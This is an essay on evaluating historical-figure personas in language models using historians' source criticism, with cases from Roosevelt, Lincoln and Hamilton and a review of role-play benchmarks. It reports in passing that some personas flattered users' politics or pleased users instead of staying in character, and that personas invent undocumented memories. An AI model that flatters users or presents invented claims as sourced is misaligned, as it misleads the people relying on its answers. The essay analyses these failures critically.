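# Evaluating Language Model Role-Play of Historical Figures with Historians' Source Criticism

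## Role-playing models and the historian's way of testing sources

In historical role-play, a language model (an AI system that generates text) answers questions in the first person as someone from the past, such as Abraham Lincoln, Socrates or Cleopatra. The person it speaks as is its persona, which a developer or user sets through instructions, supplied documents or training. People long dead can be known only through the record, which is all the surviving evidence about them, including its gaps. Historians have spent centuries judging how far to trust letters, chronicles and charters, and their procedure, called source criticism, also applies to a model's portrayals of historical figures.

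On 1 July 2026 President Donald Trump visited the new Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in Medora, North Dakota, where a life-size video figure of Roosevelt, US president from 1901 to 1909, answers visitors aloud. Trump asked whether Roosevelt considered the Panama Canal his greatest achievement. *President Trump Chats With AI Teddy Roosevelt About the Panama Canal* (Novak, 2026) quotes the answer from videos of the visit. The figure first said yes and called the canal "one of my proudest battles", but then said that it measured its greatest work by lives improved, and listed parks, safe food and drugs, and the "square deal", Roosevelt's name for his domestic programme. It added that watching the steam shovels had made it feel that it was leaving a mark that could last.

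The persona's answer sounds like Roosevelt, and his administration did do the things on the list. Roosevelt also left statements on nearly the same question. In *The Monroe Doctrine and the Panama Canal*, a chapter of his 1913 autobiography, he called the canal by far his most important action in foreign affairs. Two years earlier, at the dedication of an Arizona dam, he named the canal and the irrigation of the West as the material achievements that made him proudest, according to the archive's summary of his *Speech at Roosevelt, Arizona* (1911). Neither statement contradicts the persona, but each has a limit ("in foreign affairs", "material") that Trump's question lacked, and neither ranks the canal below parks or food laws, as the persona did. The persona also leaves out irrigation, which Roosevelt put beside the canal in 1911. Roosevelt did travel to Panama in 1906 and see the steam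 shovels at work, but a claim about what he felt there needs a letter or diary to support it. The answer presents well-documented claims and claims with no apparent source in the same confident voice.

### How a model comes to play a person

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. For example, if the text is "speak softly and carry a big" and the next word is "stick", a model that gave "stick" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1, while one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the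 text is true or who wrote it, so a sentence from Roosevelt's letters and a sentence from a calendar of misattributed quotations count equally unless the developers weight them differently.

Developers then collect judgements about which of two answers is better, originally from people and now partly from other models, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. This produces a default character, the stable manner and values a model shows when nobody has asked it to play a part. The same training also affects personas, because most people who rate answers can tell whether one reads pleasantly, but few can check it against Roosevelt's correspondence.

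The simplest way to make a persona is to type an instruction such as "answer as Theodore Roosevelt". The model then draws on its general training, and the result is usually a composite persona that blends every period of the person's life with later retellings. Developers who want more control put documents into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Often a search program picks passages from an archive that match the question. The designers can then show a passage beside the answer, although the model can still add material from its general training. Developers can also train the model further on the person's own letters, speeches and books. This shifts its vocabulary and opinions towards the person's, but nobody can trace a given sentence to the passage behind it. The most laborious method is to train a model from scratch only on texts written before a given date. If the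 texts are dated correctly, such a period-only model has no information about later events, but it also has far less text to learn from.

Public descriptions often leave the method unclear. According to blooloop's *AI-powered Theodore Roosevelt to debut in new presidential library* (2026), the makers trained the Medora figure on hundreds of thousands of documents "relating to" Roosevelt. Lina Colucci, head of LemonSlice, which supplied the moving image, told Novak that the material was Roosevelt's speeches, letters and books. These may not be the same collection, because documents relating to a man include other people's writing about him. In announcements of this kind, "trained" can also mean either putting documents in the prompt or training the model further. blooloop also promised visitors that Roosevelt would answer "in his own words", but quoted a Microsoft director as saying that no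 two conversations are the same. A system that composes new sentences for each visitor cannot be limited to sentences Roosevelt wrote or said. Colucci also mentioned an editorial rule that everything the figure says should suit a PG-13 audience, with a further mode for children.

Orfanidou (2026) reported in July, in *Μπορεί ένας πίνακας να μιλήσει;*, that the Harvard Art Museums have also tried a talking Madame de Pompadour, the mistress of Louis XV whose portrait by François Boucher is in their collection. For classrooms, Humy.ai advertises more than 1,200 historical figures in *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers* and says that 90 schools, districts and universities use its service, which it also sells to museums and to history enthusiasts at home. These numbers are the company's own. It also promises that every quotation comes from a real document and links to the page it came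 from. Even if the company keeps that promise, the link supports only the quoted words, not the sentences the model puts around them.

Some sellers concede the danger. In *When Historical Figures Speak Again, Stewardship Cannot End at Launch*, an article sponsored by the vendor Ailias, Hardaker (2026) warns that a beautifully produced figure can still be historically unreliable and can appear to offer memories and opinions that nobody documented. The warning is correct, although Ailias has an interest in museums believing that such figures need careful management.

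### The steps of source criticism

Historians use source criticism to decide what a document is, where it comes from and how far to believe it. Ernst Bernheim set out the procedure for German students in his *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode* (1889). In *Introduction to the Study of History*, the French historians Langlois and Seignobos (1906) gave it the form that many later courses followed.

Source criticism starts by sorting the evidence. A primary source comes from the time and people under study, and a secondary source is a later account of them. The label depends on the question. A 1950s biography of Roosevelt is a secondary source on Roosevelt, but a primary source on what people in the 1950s thought of him. Bernheim also distinguished remains, which are left over from ordinary business (a receipt, a coin, a statute), from accounts, which somebody composed to inform others. Martha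 Howell and Walter Prevenier keep a similar division in *From Reliable Sources* (2001). Marc Bloch, who wrote *The Historian's Craft* during the Second World War, particularly liked witnesses who never meant to testify, because a person who is not addressing posterity has less reason to mislead it.

Historians use external criticism to check whether a document is what it appears to be. The handbook's table of contents, reproduced in *Seeing History*, lists three tasks under this heading: recovering what the author actually wrote, establishing who the author was, and classifying the sources. The aim is to establish provenance, the chain from a statement back to the document or witness it came from. A famous success is Lorenzo Valla's exposure in 1440 of a forged imperial grant to the popes.

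In internal criticism, a historian takes a genuine document and asks what its author meant, was in a position to know, and wanted. Langlois and Seignobos devote a chapter to the "good faith and accuracy" of authors. Good faith does not guarantee accuracy, because an honest witness may have stood too far away to see. A source's tendency is the slant it gets from its author's interests, loyalties or audience. A historian who finds a tendency can still use the source, but knows which statements need support from elsewhere.

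That support is corroboration, and it counts only between independent sources, meaning that neither copies the other and they share no common origin. In the Medora exchange, for example, the Associated Press report *President Trump talks to AI President Teddy Roosevelt* (Dura and Binkley, 2026) gives the same substance as Novak. Dura and Binkley count as a second witness if they heard the answer in the room, but not if they watched the same clip.

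Dating a source establishes when its author wrote, and so which events were still in the future. The hardest part is interpreting an author's silence. Langlois and Seignobos allowed an argument from silence, which infers that something didn't happen because a source doesn't mention it, only if the author meant to record every fact of that kind and was in a position to know them all, or if the fact was too striking to leave out. Otherwise, a gap in the record leaves the question open.

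To study how people test historical sources, the educational psychologist Sam Wineburg had eight historians and eight able high-school students think aloud as they read eight texts about the Battle of Lexington, the opening battle of the American Revolutionary War (*On the Reading of Historical Texts*, 1991). The historians checked who had written a text before reading it 98% of the time, while the students did so 31% of the time. American schools now teach this habit, called sourcing, together with contextualising, which Education Week (2012) describes as getting a full picture of what was happening at the time, and corroborating, which means comparing conflicting accounts. The Truman Library (2019) also asks pupils, in its classroom questions, to guess what an author will say before they read the text.

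The historians in Wineburg's study ranked a school textbook last for trustworthiness, below an extract from a novel. The textbook described the colonial militia standing their ground at Lexington, which primary accounts from both sides contradict. A student with perfect grades ranked it first because it was "just reporting the facts". Sixteen readers and one battle are a small base for percentages, but Wineburg could rule out the obvious explanation that the historians simply knew more about the Revolution. Two of the students identified more names and terms from the period than one of the historians did, and a medievalist who could identify only a third of them still read the documents much as the specialists did, so questioning a text is a separate skill from knowing many facts. The students trusted the textbook because its prose was smooth and seemed to have no author. A persona's answer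 is just as smooth, and it is presented as the words of a famous person.

### One letter, step by step

On 26 January 1900 Roosevelt, then governor of New York, sent Henry Sprague, a state assemblyman, a two-page typed letter. Roosevelt had just forced his party's leaders to drop Louis Payn, the insurance commissioner, whom he thought dishonest. He told Sprague that he had always been fond of a West African proverb, "Speak softly and carry a big stick; you will go far." He wrote that the party organisation would not have backed him without the stick, and that he would not have had ten votes if he had blustered.

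The letter exists in two copies. The heirs of Roosevelt's son gave the carbon from his letterbook to the Library of Congress, as the Library's *Speak Softly* records. The signed original reached a dealer, whose transcription appears in Raab Collection's *Theodore Roosevelt*. Forgery is unlikely because one copy comes through the sender's family and the other traces back to the recipient. But the two copies count as only one witness to the events, because both were typed at one sitting. The dealer's transcription also needs textual criticism, because it has Roosevelt abusing a "Pankhurst", the name of an English suffragist who had no part in an Albany appointment. The name is more likely Parkhurst, a New York clergyman who campaigned against corruption, and checking either copy would settle it. The dealer also calls the letter the first instance of the phrase, while the Library writes only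 that it is "thought to be" the first recorded use. The dealer had a commercial reason to make the stronger claim, since the letter was for sale at an asking price of $200,000, according to History News Network's *TR's 'speak softly, carry a big stick' letter for sale*.

Roosevelt's letter celebrated a victory over a state appointment, but he wrote it five days before the state senate confirmed Payn's replacement on 31 January. He admitted that he would not feel easy until the senate had voted. The saying's famous link to foreign policy appears in a speech at the Minnesota State Fair on 2 September 1901, where Roosevelt applied it to the Navy and to the Monroe Doctrine, the policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas.

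He had run the fight himself, so he is a first-rate witness to his own tactics and mood, but he was also boasting to an ally. His remark about the ten votes is an estimate of something that never happened. His account of his critics' motives is poor evidence about the critics, though it shows his temper well.

Corroboration fails for the proverb's origin. WIST's *I have always been fond of the West African proverb* quotes Roosevelt's 1901 speech as calling it "a homely adage", while Mental Floss' *When Theodore Roosevelt Urged Americans to "Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick"* has "the old proverb". Neither passage mentions Africa. Even if one did, it would not be independent evidence, because Roosevelt would be repeating his own claim. Later books of quotations that took the attribution from his letter are not independent either. Showing that the saying is West African would require a source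 from the region that does not derive from Roosevelt. A persona that called it a West African proverb would be repeating Roosevelt correctly but might still be wrong about the proverb's origin.

He doesn't say in the letter where he heard the proverb. The omission isn't evidence of anything, since a governor pleased with himself had no reason to explain his source to a friend. But a museum visitor might well ask, and a language model playing him can easily invent a source, such as a trader, a missionary or a book at Harvard. Based on the letter and the speech, the supported answer is that nobody knows where he heard it.

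### A witness nobody can question

Historians already ask such questions about AI output in general. The Critical AI Literacy Team's teaching exercise *Understanding AI as a Historical Source* (2024) has students examine a model's answer for provenance, authority, accuracy, bias and purpose. External criticism is quick with a persona, since we know that Roosevelt did not write the Medora answer. It is a text from 2026, a primary source on what Microsoft and LemonSlice built and at best a secondary source on the president. The historian can then break the answer into separate claims and trace each one, much as Langlois and Seignobos advised readers to judge a document statement by statement instead of accepting or rejecting it whole.

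Historians' source criticism does not rule out impersonation. Wineburg heard a historian slip into the voice of Joseph Warren, the Massachusetts leader whose letter she was reading ("we are as innocent as lambs"), then laugh at the performance and step out of it. In a pilot session, another historian deepened his voice, dangled his pencil like a pipe and played Ezra Stiles, president of Yale in 1775, as the voice of high Episcopalian orthodoxy. The portrayal was vivid but wrong, because Stiles and Yale were Congregationalist. A colleague could correct the error because there are records of religious affiliation.

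There is no record of a dead man's opinion on a question nobody asked him. The maker of a persona of a living person can show that person the answers and ask which are wrong, but Roosevelt died in 1919. Questioning the model instead does not help either. In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Waddington (2026) describes how ChatGPT led her to a genuine entry in Goebbels' diary about an antisemitic children's book, but in a later session generated the false claim that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. She caught the error because she already knew the material, and she found the systems' explanations of their own failures no more reliable than the rest of their output. A visitor in Medora who doubts the answer about the canal can read Roosevelt's speech of 1911 and chapter of 1913, but in both he was addressing other people and answering somewhat different questions.

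## Fidelity: faithful to the person, the record or the reputation

A visitor who calls the Medora figure true to life could mean that it matches Roosevelt as he was, the surviving record, his public reputation, or the Roosevelt the visitor expected to meet. These can differ a great deal. Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, is popularly seen as a plain opponent of slavery, a reputation the 2015 musical *Hamilton* helped to spread. The record is less flattering, as Thomas points out in *The Miranda Hypothesis* (2026), a talk to AI engineers. Hamilton belonged to the New York Manumission Society, but he also handled transactions involving enslaved people for his in-laws and clients. How he reconciled the two is a question about the man himself, and the record may not show it. A visitor who knows Hamilton only from the ten-dollar bill may just expect a banker.

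Researchers have directly measured how well personas match living people. Park and colleagues, whose results *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, built a persona from each interview and had the personas answer a standard social survey. People don't answer the same survey identically twice, so the researchers divided the personas' accuracy by the accuracy with which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers and the personas matched 68%, the score would be 68/80, or 85%. The personas built from interviews did score 85%, while those built only from demographic facts scored about 70%.

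Researchers cannot survey Lincoln, so the closest substitute is to withhold some of his letters from the model and check whether the persona predicts them. But any published letter is probably already in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet. Even if the letters were not in the training data, the test would compare the persona with more of the record, not with Lincoln himself. For dead people, researchers can therefore measure at most agreement with the record, and only where a record exists and the grader has read it. Reputation is easier to measure because researchers can poll people, and they can measure expectation by asking the hearer. However, a high score on either is weak evidence that the persona matches the record unless the people answering know the record well.

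### An answer, a record and a date

Fidelity is agreement between what a persona says and what the record supports for that person at a stated date. Lincoln's wartime view of presidential power is well documented, but it is the wrong answer for a Lincoln speaking in 1848. Later documents can be used for 1848 if they describe that year, although a friend's memoir is usually weaker evidence than a letter written at the time.

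A historian who checks an answer claim by claim can also score it. If the answer makes *n* claims and the record supports *s* of them, the ratio *s*/*n* falls with each invented claim. A persona could get a perfect ratio by saying only "I was president", so the historian also needs a list of the *m* points that the record supports in reply to the question. If the answer includes *k* of them, *k*/*m* measures its coverage. The Medora figure didn't mention irrigation, which lowers *k*/*m* but doesn't change *s*/*n*. Both ratios weight trivial and central claims equally, so the historian still has to judge which errors matter.

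Convincingness is how much an answer sounds like the person to those who hear it, whether or not the record supports it. Personality consistency is a separate property. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* presents automatic measures of whether a persona's lines agree with its instructions and its own earlier lines, and a training method that cut inconsistency by over 55%. But a simulated Roosevelt who invents a missionary as the source of his proverb is still consistent if he names the same missionary every time.

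Fidelity can also differ from general factual accuracy. A faithful Roosevelt persona would repeat his doubtful "West African" proverb. In *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a Russian monk in the year 1125 and asked who directed the film *Inception*. The model named Christopher Nolan, which is true but completely unfaithful to the character.

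### What role-play tests measure

The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) divides tests of role-play into two groups. Some measure general abilities that matter for any character, such as fluency and engagement. Others, often using personality questionnaires, measure "character fidelity", or how well the model reproduces a particular character.

The best-known personality test, *INCHARACTER* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), turned questionnaire items such as "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" into open questions and put each one to the persona in a separate conversation. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) then rated the persona on each trait. GPT-4's ratings differed from a human's by less than one point in 82 of 100 sample cases. The team compared the ratings with votes on the Personality Database, a website where fans classify characters.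 A character counted as extraverted, for example, if more than 60% of voters said so, and as introverted if fewer than 40% did. The team ignored traits where the vote fell in between.

The best result was agreement on 80.7% of traits in the 16 Personalities questionnaire, where guessing would get about 50%. The same method reached 76.6% on the Big Five, which psychologists use more widely. Whole profiles on 16 Personalities matched in 44.8% of cases, roughly what one would expect if errors on its four traits were independent (0.807⁴ ≈ 0.42).

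Thomas presents the 80.7% as a rating of Hamilton, but Hamilton was not in the test. An appendix lists all 32 characters, among them Hermione Granger, James Bond and Shrek, and the only real person is the singer Jim Morrison. Hermione exists only in the books and films, so for her the person and the record are the same, and fans who vote on her personality have usually read or watched most of that record. Her reputation is therefore a fair substitute for the record. Hamilton's would be a much worse one, because far more people have seen the musical than have read his papers. Wang and colleagues accurately describe their labels as "human-perceived" personalities, and concede that a single fixed label misses how a character changes.

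In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested role-play with scenes instead of questionnaires. They extracted 29,798 conversations among 17,966 characters from 771 well-known books, and trained two models on the characters' lines. In the test, a model plays each character in a scene, and a model judge compares the result with the original dialogue and deducts points for faults. The larger CoSER model also scored 75.80% on InCharacter. Comparing with the original dialogue brings the test closer to the record, but it requires a novelist to have written the character's lines for that scene, so it can't be used to check Roosevelt's reply to Trump, which has no original.

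Several tests score knowledge separately from personality. *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) has separate marks for memorisation and hallucination (invented content). *PsyMem* (2025) combines true-or-false questions about a character's memories with a formula for how closely its traits match. Under that formula, a persona that misses every trait by one point on a five-point scale still scores 0.75. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) tested personas with the names removed to examine how a character's name biases the results by cueing what a model already knows about the character. *ArcANE* (2026) examines whether role-playing models stay in character "at the right time".

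### Thomas's argument about what tests miss

Thomas argues that historical personas fail mainly by anachronistically blending different periods and retellings, and that existing tests cannot detect this because they reward fluency and a stable personality.

The claim about what tests reward is partly right. CharacterEval, one of the tests Peng and Chen used, scores fluency, human-likeness and empathy. But InCharacter gives the opposite account of the field's history, saying that it added personality because earlier tests concentrated on knowledge and style. InCharacter doesn't simply reward pleasant conversation either. Personas from the company Character.AI gave human-like answers but tended to please the user instead of staying in character, so they matched only 52.9% of traits on 16 Personalities, against 79.3% for personas that the researchers built on GPT-3.5. Thomas also credits "Wang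 and colleagues" with showing that automated graders prefer fluency to the record. The name fits more than one paper, but CoSER makes a narrower point, that model judges are biased by an answer's length and position and may not know the character. It remains true that neither InCharacter nor CoSER checks a historical person's answers against documents from a stated date.

Thomas supports the claim about blending with a few striking answers from models playing Hamilton and Lincoln, and with the explanation that famous retellings heavily outweigh documents in training text. He hasn't counted how often blending occurs compared with other failures, such as invented anecdotes or flattery of the user, and his planned experiment on Lincoln had no results when he gave the talk. Blending certainly happens, but this evidence doesn't yet show that it is the main failure.

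The conclusion also depends on personality scores being a poor guide to fidelity. Thomas puts this strongly: "Convincingness and fidelity are independent properties." His examples show that an answer can have one without the other, but a persona's score on one probably still gives some information about its score on the other. Temperament is part of the record, so a timid Roosevelt would be unfaithful as well as unconvincing. A model with better information about a person should also tend to do better on both.

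The best evidence that the two can differ widely comes from El Boudouri and colleagues, who tested three 2024 models on invented characters. They compared the models' yes-or-no decisions with the majority choice of human volunteers, and searched the models' other answers for knowledge the character should not have.

| Model | Decisions and morals | Keeping to the character's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
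| GPT-4o | 71.41% | 5.81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.86% | 59.75% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.59% | 48.13% |

GPT-4o and Gemini scored about the same on decisions, yet differed by 54 points on knowledge. But three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and decisions are only a rough substitute for personality. The small Llama model's result is also hard to interpret, because it scored well below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, and a model that fails to answer also avoids the forbidden knowledge. Only 241 of the 9,018 scenarios tested knowledge.

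In InCharacter, GPT-3.5 personas given only a short description matched 78.5% of the characters' traits on 16 Personalities. Adding much more of the record, in the form of the characters' past dialogue and experiences, raised the score only to 79.3%, though GPT-3.5's training data probably already covered these famous characters. InCharacter also rewrote questions about things outside a character's world, such as films for Harry Potter, and the score rose from 80.7% to 81.8%. This small rise is weak evidence that anachronism barely affects personality scores, because only 136 of the 1,920 pairings of question and character were changed. Even a serious problem in those pairings could have had little effect on the total.

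We can therefore accept a weaker version of Thomas's conclusion, that a high personality score gives little assurance that a historical persona is faithful. A test that checked knowledge against dated documents could still detect blending.

### Chatbots of dead relatives

Hearers' expectations matter most when the hearer knew the person. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (*Designing Conversations with the Dead*, 2026) recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or close friend. Each participant described the dead person's character and way of speaking, then exchanged typed messages with two chatbots for about 20 minutes each, in random order. One chatbot spoke as the dead person and the other spoke about them. A researcher passed messages to and from GPT-4 by hand and lightly edited the replies, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The team then interviewed the participants and looked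 for common themes.

Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One man's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and the man could not get back into the conversation. A woman whose grandmother would have called her "mija" noticed the chatbot using other Spanish endearments that her grandmother never used, but carried on. Another woman thought the chatbot that spoke *about* her grandmother was the better likeness, because her grandmother also used to talk at her without pausing.

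*Science News* ran the story as *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners — even when the bots get the facts wrong* (Hulick, 2026). The study supports the headline as a description of what participants said they valued, but Manning and colleagues never scored the replies for accuracy. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, so they could not have caught many errors. Still, a mourner's feeling that a reply sounds right can be evidence of accuracy. Whether a grandmother said "mija" is a fact about her, and her granddaughter is an excellent witness to it. Nobody alive remembers how Lincoln greeted people, so a museum visitor's feeling that a Lincoln persona sounds right comes from films, schoolbooks and other portrayals, and is much weaker evidence.

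### Two Lincolns

A student might ask two personas of Lincoln when a president may go to war without Congress. Both are set in February 1848, when Lincoln was a congressman opposed to President Polk's war with Mexico. The first replies in rolling sentences that the president has "inherent executive authority to act decisively in moments of national emergency", an answer Thomas got from a model playing Lincoln. The second says in flat prose that the Constitution gives Congress the power to make war because kings used to drag their people into wars and the framers wanted to stop one man from doing so. The real Lincoln made the second argument, in much better prose, in a letter to his law partner William Herndon on 15 February 1848.

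Thomas would fail the eloquent Lincoln and call the flat one a partial success. He left voice out of his marking scheme on a historian's advice, because fluent period prose can hide reasoning from the wrong century. That goes a little too far, because Lincoln's prose is also part of the record. When he objected that Herndon's view "places our president where kings have always stood", the phrasing was part of his argument, so a flat Lincoln leaves out something the documents support.

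Any student can tell that an answer is dull, but only someone who knows the letter, or the politics of 1848, can tell that the eloquent answer has the wrong doctrine. Averaging the marks would hide the difference between these faults. If the eloquent Lincoln gets 10 for voice and 2 for content, and the flat one gets 2 and 10, both average 6. A grader can avoid the tie by setting a minimum mark for content, which the eloquent Lincoln would miss, and comparing voices only among the answers that reach it.

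## Where the persona comes from: provenance and independent sources

A grader must trace each claim to a document to tell which of the two Lincolns has the right doctrine. This is hard because a persona usually answers without citing sources, and the model learned from text that repeats the same stories many times, often from sources that are not independent.

### Three witnesses or one

Suppose a historian gives a story one chance in five of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then finds a witness who would be four times as likely to report the story if it were true as if it were false. This ratio is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by it. With three independent witnesses of this quality, she gets

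1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16,

or odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if the second and third witnesses merely copied the first, they would have written the same thing whether or not the story was true. Their likelihood ratios are 1, and the result is

1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1,

which is even odds, or 50%. A hundred more copies would leave it at 50%. There are also cases in between. If each of the two later authors checked the archives and would have dropped a false story half the time, each contributes a ratio of 2, and the probability is 80%. Historians rarely have such numbers, but they look for copying for this reason. Shared mistakes are a good sign of it, because independent witnesses often agree on the truth but seldom make the same error.

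Smithsonian Magazine's *New Research Suggests Alexander Hamilton Was a Slave Owner* traces the belief that Hamilton never owned slaves to a biography by his son John, who was eleven when Hamilton died. Later writers who repeated John's claim added no independent evidence. Hamilton's grandson Allan called the claim untrue and pointed to slave purchases recorded in Hamilton's account books.

Copying happens on the other side of the dispute too. In 2020 Jessie Serfilippi, an interpreter at the Schuyler Mansion, the Albany home of Hamilton's in-laws, argued from letters and the same account books that Hamilton had enslaved people. Los Angeles Times' *Researcher finds evidence Alexander Hamilton owned slaves* (2020), Boston 1775's *The Facts about Alexander Hamilton and Slavery* (2020) and Bunk all reported her findings, but they count as one source because all three rely on her paper. Serfilippi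 and the grandson both read the same account books, so their agreement makes a misreading less likely but doesn't rule out misleading entries in the books themselves.

### How a model counts copies

Training a language model does not distinguish independent sources from repetitions of a single source. Suppose 100 passages in the training text raise the question of whether Hamilton owned slaves, and 90 continue with "never". If the model gives "never" the probability *p*, its average penalty is −0.9 log *p* − 0.1 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.9. The model therefore learns to write "never" nine times out of ten, even if all 90 passages derive from one of Hamilton's sons rather than from 90 separate witnesses.

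Developers commonly delete near-identical pages before training, but retellings in different words remain. A model doesn't always repeat the most common version of a story, because a prompt written like a Treasury letter makes different continuations likely than one written like a fan forum. Still, the penalty never rewards a model for recognizing that 90 passages have one origin.

### The Miranda hypothesis

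Thomas built a set of prompt files for creating historical personas and sent it in February 2026 to Rick Halpern, an emeritus historian at the University of Toronto. Halpern objected that the files identified each persona by name but not by date, although people change over their lifetimes. His objection led to the Miranda hypothesis, which Thomas (2026) named in *The Halpern Memo* after Lin-Manuel Miranda, author of the musical *Hamilton*.

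In the later talk, Thomas divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that popular retellings of a famous person outweigh that person's own documents in training text. The second is that training compresses both into the same parameters without ranking a letter from 1789 above a tweet from 2019. The third is that the resulting persona is therefore a composite that is fluent and morally agreeable to modern users but does not match the person at any moment of their life.

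The memo charts the text associated with Hamilton's name as 62% from the musical and commentary on it, 18% from biographies and their marketing, 12% from general references and 8% from Hamilton's own writings. Thomas labels the chart an "illustrative model" and says the exact proportions are unknown, so the figures are not data or a usable estimate. The talk instead compares the vast amount of text the musical inspired with the *Federalist Papers*, which run to about 175,000 words. But James Madison and John Jay wrote part of the *Federalist*, and Hamilton's collected papers fill 27 volumes, which anyone can read online. Websites and textbooks also copy the documents as well as the songs. There may well still be more text from retellings than from documents, but nobody has published a count.

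The memo's other evidence comes from a session with personas of Washington, Hamilton, Jefferson and Benjamin Franklin. They were more egalitarian than the record warrants and discussed modern economics with ease, and Hamilton sounded like a stage performer. Thomas takes this as a sign of the musical's influence, but also reports that the personas were notably sympathetic to the questioner's politics. A model that flatters its user would produce the same result. The musical also can't easily explain what the Franklin persona said, because Franklin isn't a character in it.

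### Hamilton's answer on slavery

In the talk's most important example, a model playing Hamilton answered a question about slavery. The persona called slavery a stain on the republic and a contradiction it had "opposed throughout my public life". It cited its membership of the New York Manumission Society, which campaigned to free enslaved people. It added that no nation is free while it holds men in bondage and that "we must move towards abolition".

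The membership is well documented. Hamilton's biographer Ron Chernow told Smithsonian Magazine that Hamilton was also one of the society's four legal advisers and helped to defend free Black New Yorkers whom slaveholders tried to seize. Earlier, in a 1779 letter to John Jay, Hamilton had supported a plan to enlist enslaved men as soldiers and free them, and wrote that "their natural faculties are probably as good as ours". *Opening a Door to Their Emancipation* (Newton and Hamilton, 2020) quotes the letter at length.

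The phrase "throughout my public life" is wrong even on a friendly reading, since Chernow concedes that Alexander Hamilton's anti-slavery work lapsed while he was treasury secretary. Newton and Hamilton, who wrote their essay to defend Alexander Hamilton against Serfilippi, say that he never claimed to be an abolitionist.

The persona also left out everything that historians dispute. In May 1781 Alexander Hamilton told Governor George Clinton that he would soon have money "to pay the value of the woman Mrs. H had of Mrs. Clinton". Serfilippi reads this as the purchase of an enslaved woman. Newton and Hamilton think the couple hired her for a short time. They point out that Alexander Hamilton had gone nine months without pay, that the house was temporary, and that Clinton's household in 1790 included free Black people as well as eight slaves. These points are reasonable. Their argument that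 "had" shows the woman had already left is weak, because "had of" was an ordinary way of saying "got from". The phrase "the value of the woman" fits a purchase better than wages, but the letter isn't conclusive.

Other documents are harder to reconcile with the claim that Alexander Hamilton did not own slaves. The Los Angeles Times quotes a cash-book entry for "2 Negro servants purchased by him for me". This is probably the purchase that Newton and Hamilton describe. They deny that Alexander Hamilton owned slaves, but say that his father-in-law, Philip Schuyler, bought an enslaved woman and child for him and his wife. In June 1798 Alexander Hamilton received $100 for the "term" of a "negro boy", which Serfilippi takes to mean that he had leased out a child he owned. After his death, someone settling his estate put a money value on his servants.

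Two records from 1798 come from outside Hamilton's accounts. NESRI's *Alexander Hamilton*, a page from an index of slavery records in the American Northeast, lists a "black man of Alexander Hamilton" who died in that year's yellow fever epidemic. In November, Schuyler wrote to his daughter about one of her servants, a boy named Dick, who had died of yellow fever. If both records refer to the same person, they are independent evidence that a Black servant of the Hamiltons died that year. But they are poor evidence of his legal status. The historian Leslie Harris warned in Smithsonian Magazine that New Yorkers used "servant" for enslaved, indentured and free workers alike, so every record that relies on the word is ambiguous.

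A person could oppose slavery and still own people. Gellman, in *Mastering Paradox*, describes John Jay, the Manumission Society's first president, as a "slaveholding abolitionist". So when Chernow asks whether a man who defended free Black people in court sounds invested in slavery, the answer doesn't settle whether Hamilton owned people. A faithful Hamilton persona could mention the society, the 1779 letter and the purchase by Schuyler, and decline to explain how Hamilton reconciled them, since no document explains it.

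The answer is therefore a poor portrait of Hamilton, but it is weak evidence that the persona drew on the musical. Boston 1775 notes that the picture of Hamilton as an opponent of slavery is an old one, and Chernow's biography, which inspired the musical, also presents him that way. A model's default character would also make it more likely to condemn slavery. The answer would be nearly as likely if Miranda had never written the musical, so its likelihood ratio for the hypothesis is close to 1. The line about bondage is slightly stronger evidence, because it expresses much the same thought as a line in the musical, where Hamilton's friend John Laurens sings that they will never be truly free until those in bondage have equal rights. But many anti-slavery writers said similar things.

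Several tests could do better:

- Researchers could sample passages about Hamilton from a publicly available training collection and sort them by origin, which would replace the illustrative percentages with real ones.
- They could put the slavery question to a persona of John Jay, who has no hit musical. If Jay also comes out as a spotless abolitionist, the musical isn't the main cause.
- They could look for the musical's own mistakes. Angelica Schuyler sings that her father has no sons, although he had several. A Hamilton persona that repeats this has almost certainly drawn on the musical.
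- They could train two small models on the same text, except that one collection leaves out everything about the musical. This would be the most direct test of cause, and the most expensive.

The musical has certainly influenced people. Thomas reports that visitors to the Schuyler Mansion nearly tripled within a year of the premiere, and that many arrived believing the family had only three daughters. This makes it plausible that the musical has also influenced models, but it doesn't measure that influence.

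### How Character-LLM made its Beethoven

Developers can also create retellings themselves and train a model on them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Character-LLM* for nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Julius Caesar. They wanted the models to respond as if they remembered a life instead of reciting a description of it.

Information about Beethoven came first from letters and from people who knew him. Biographers used these to write books, and volunteers summarised the books on Wikipedia. The researchers cut the Wikipedia article into pieces and gave each one to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, asking it to imagine 20 scenes based on the passage and to "try to be creative and diverse". GPT-3.5 then wrote each scene as a script with dialogue and Beethoven's private thoughts. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on about 1,600 of these scenes, totalling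 663,000 words. Even a very long Wikipedia article has perhaps 20,000 words, so nearly all of the training text was elaboration. Spartacus and Socrates, who left no writings, got scripts of similar length.

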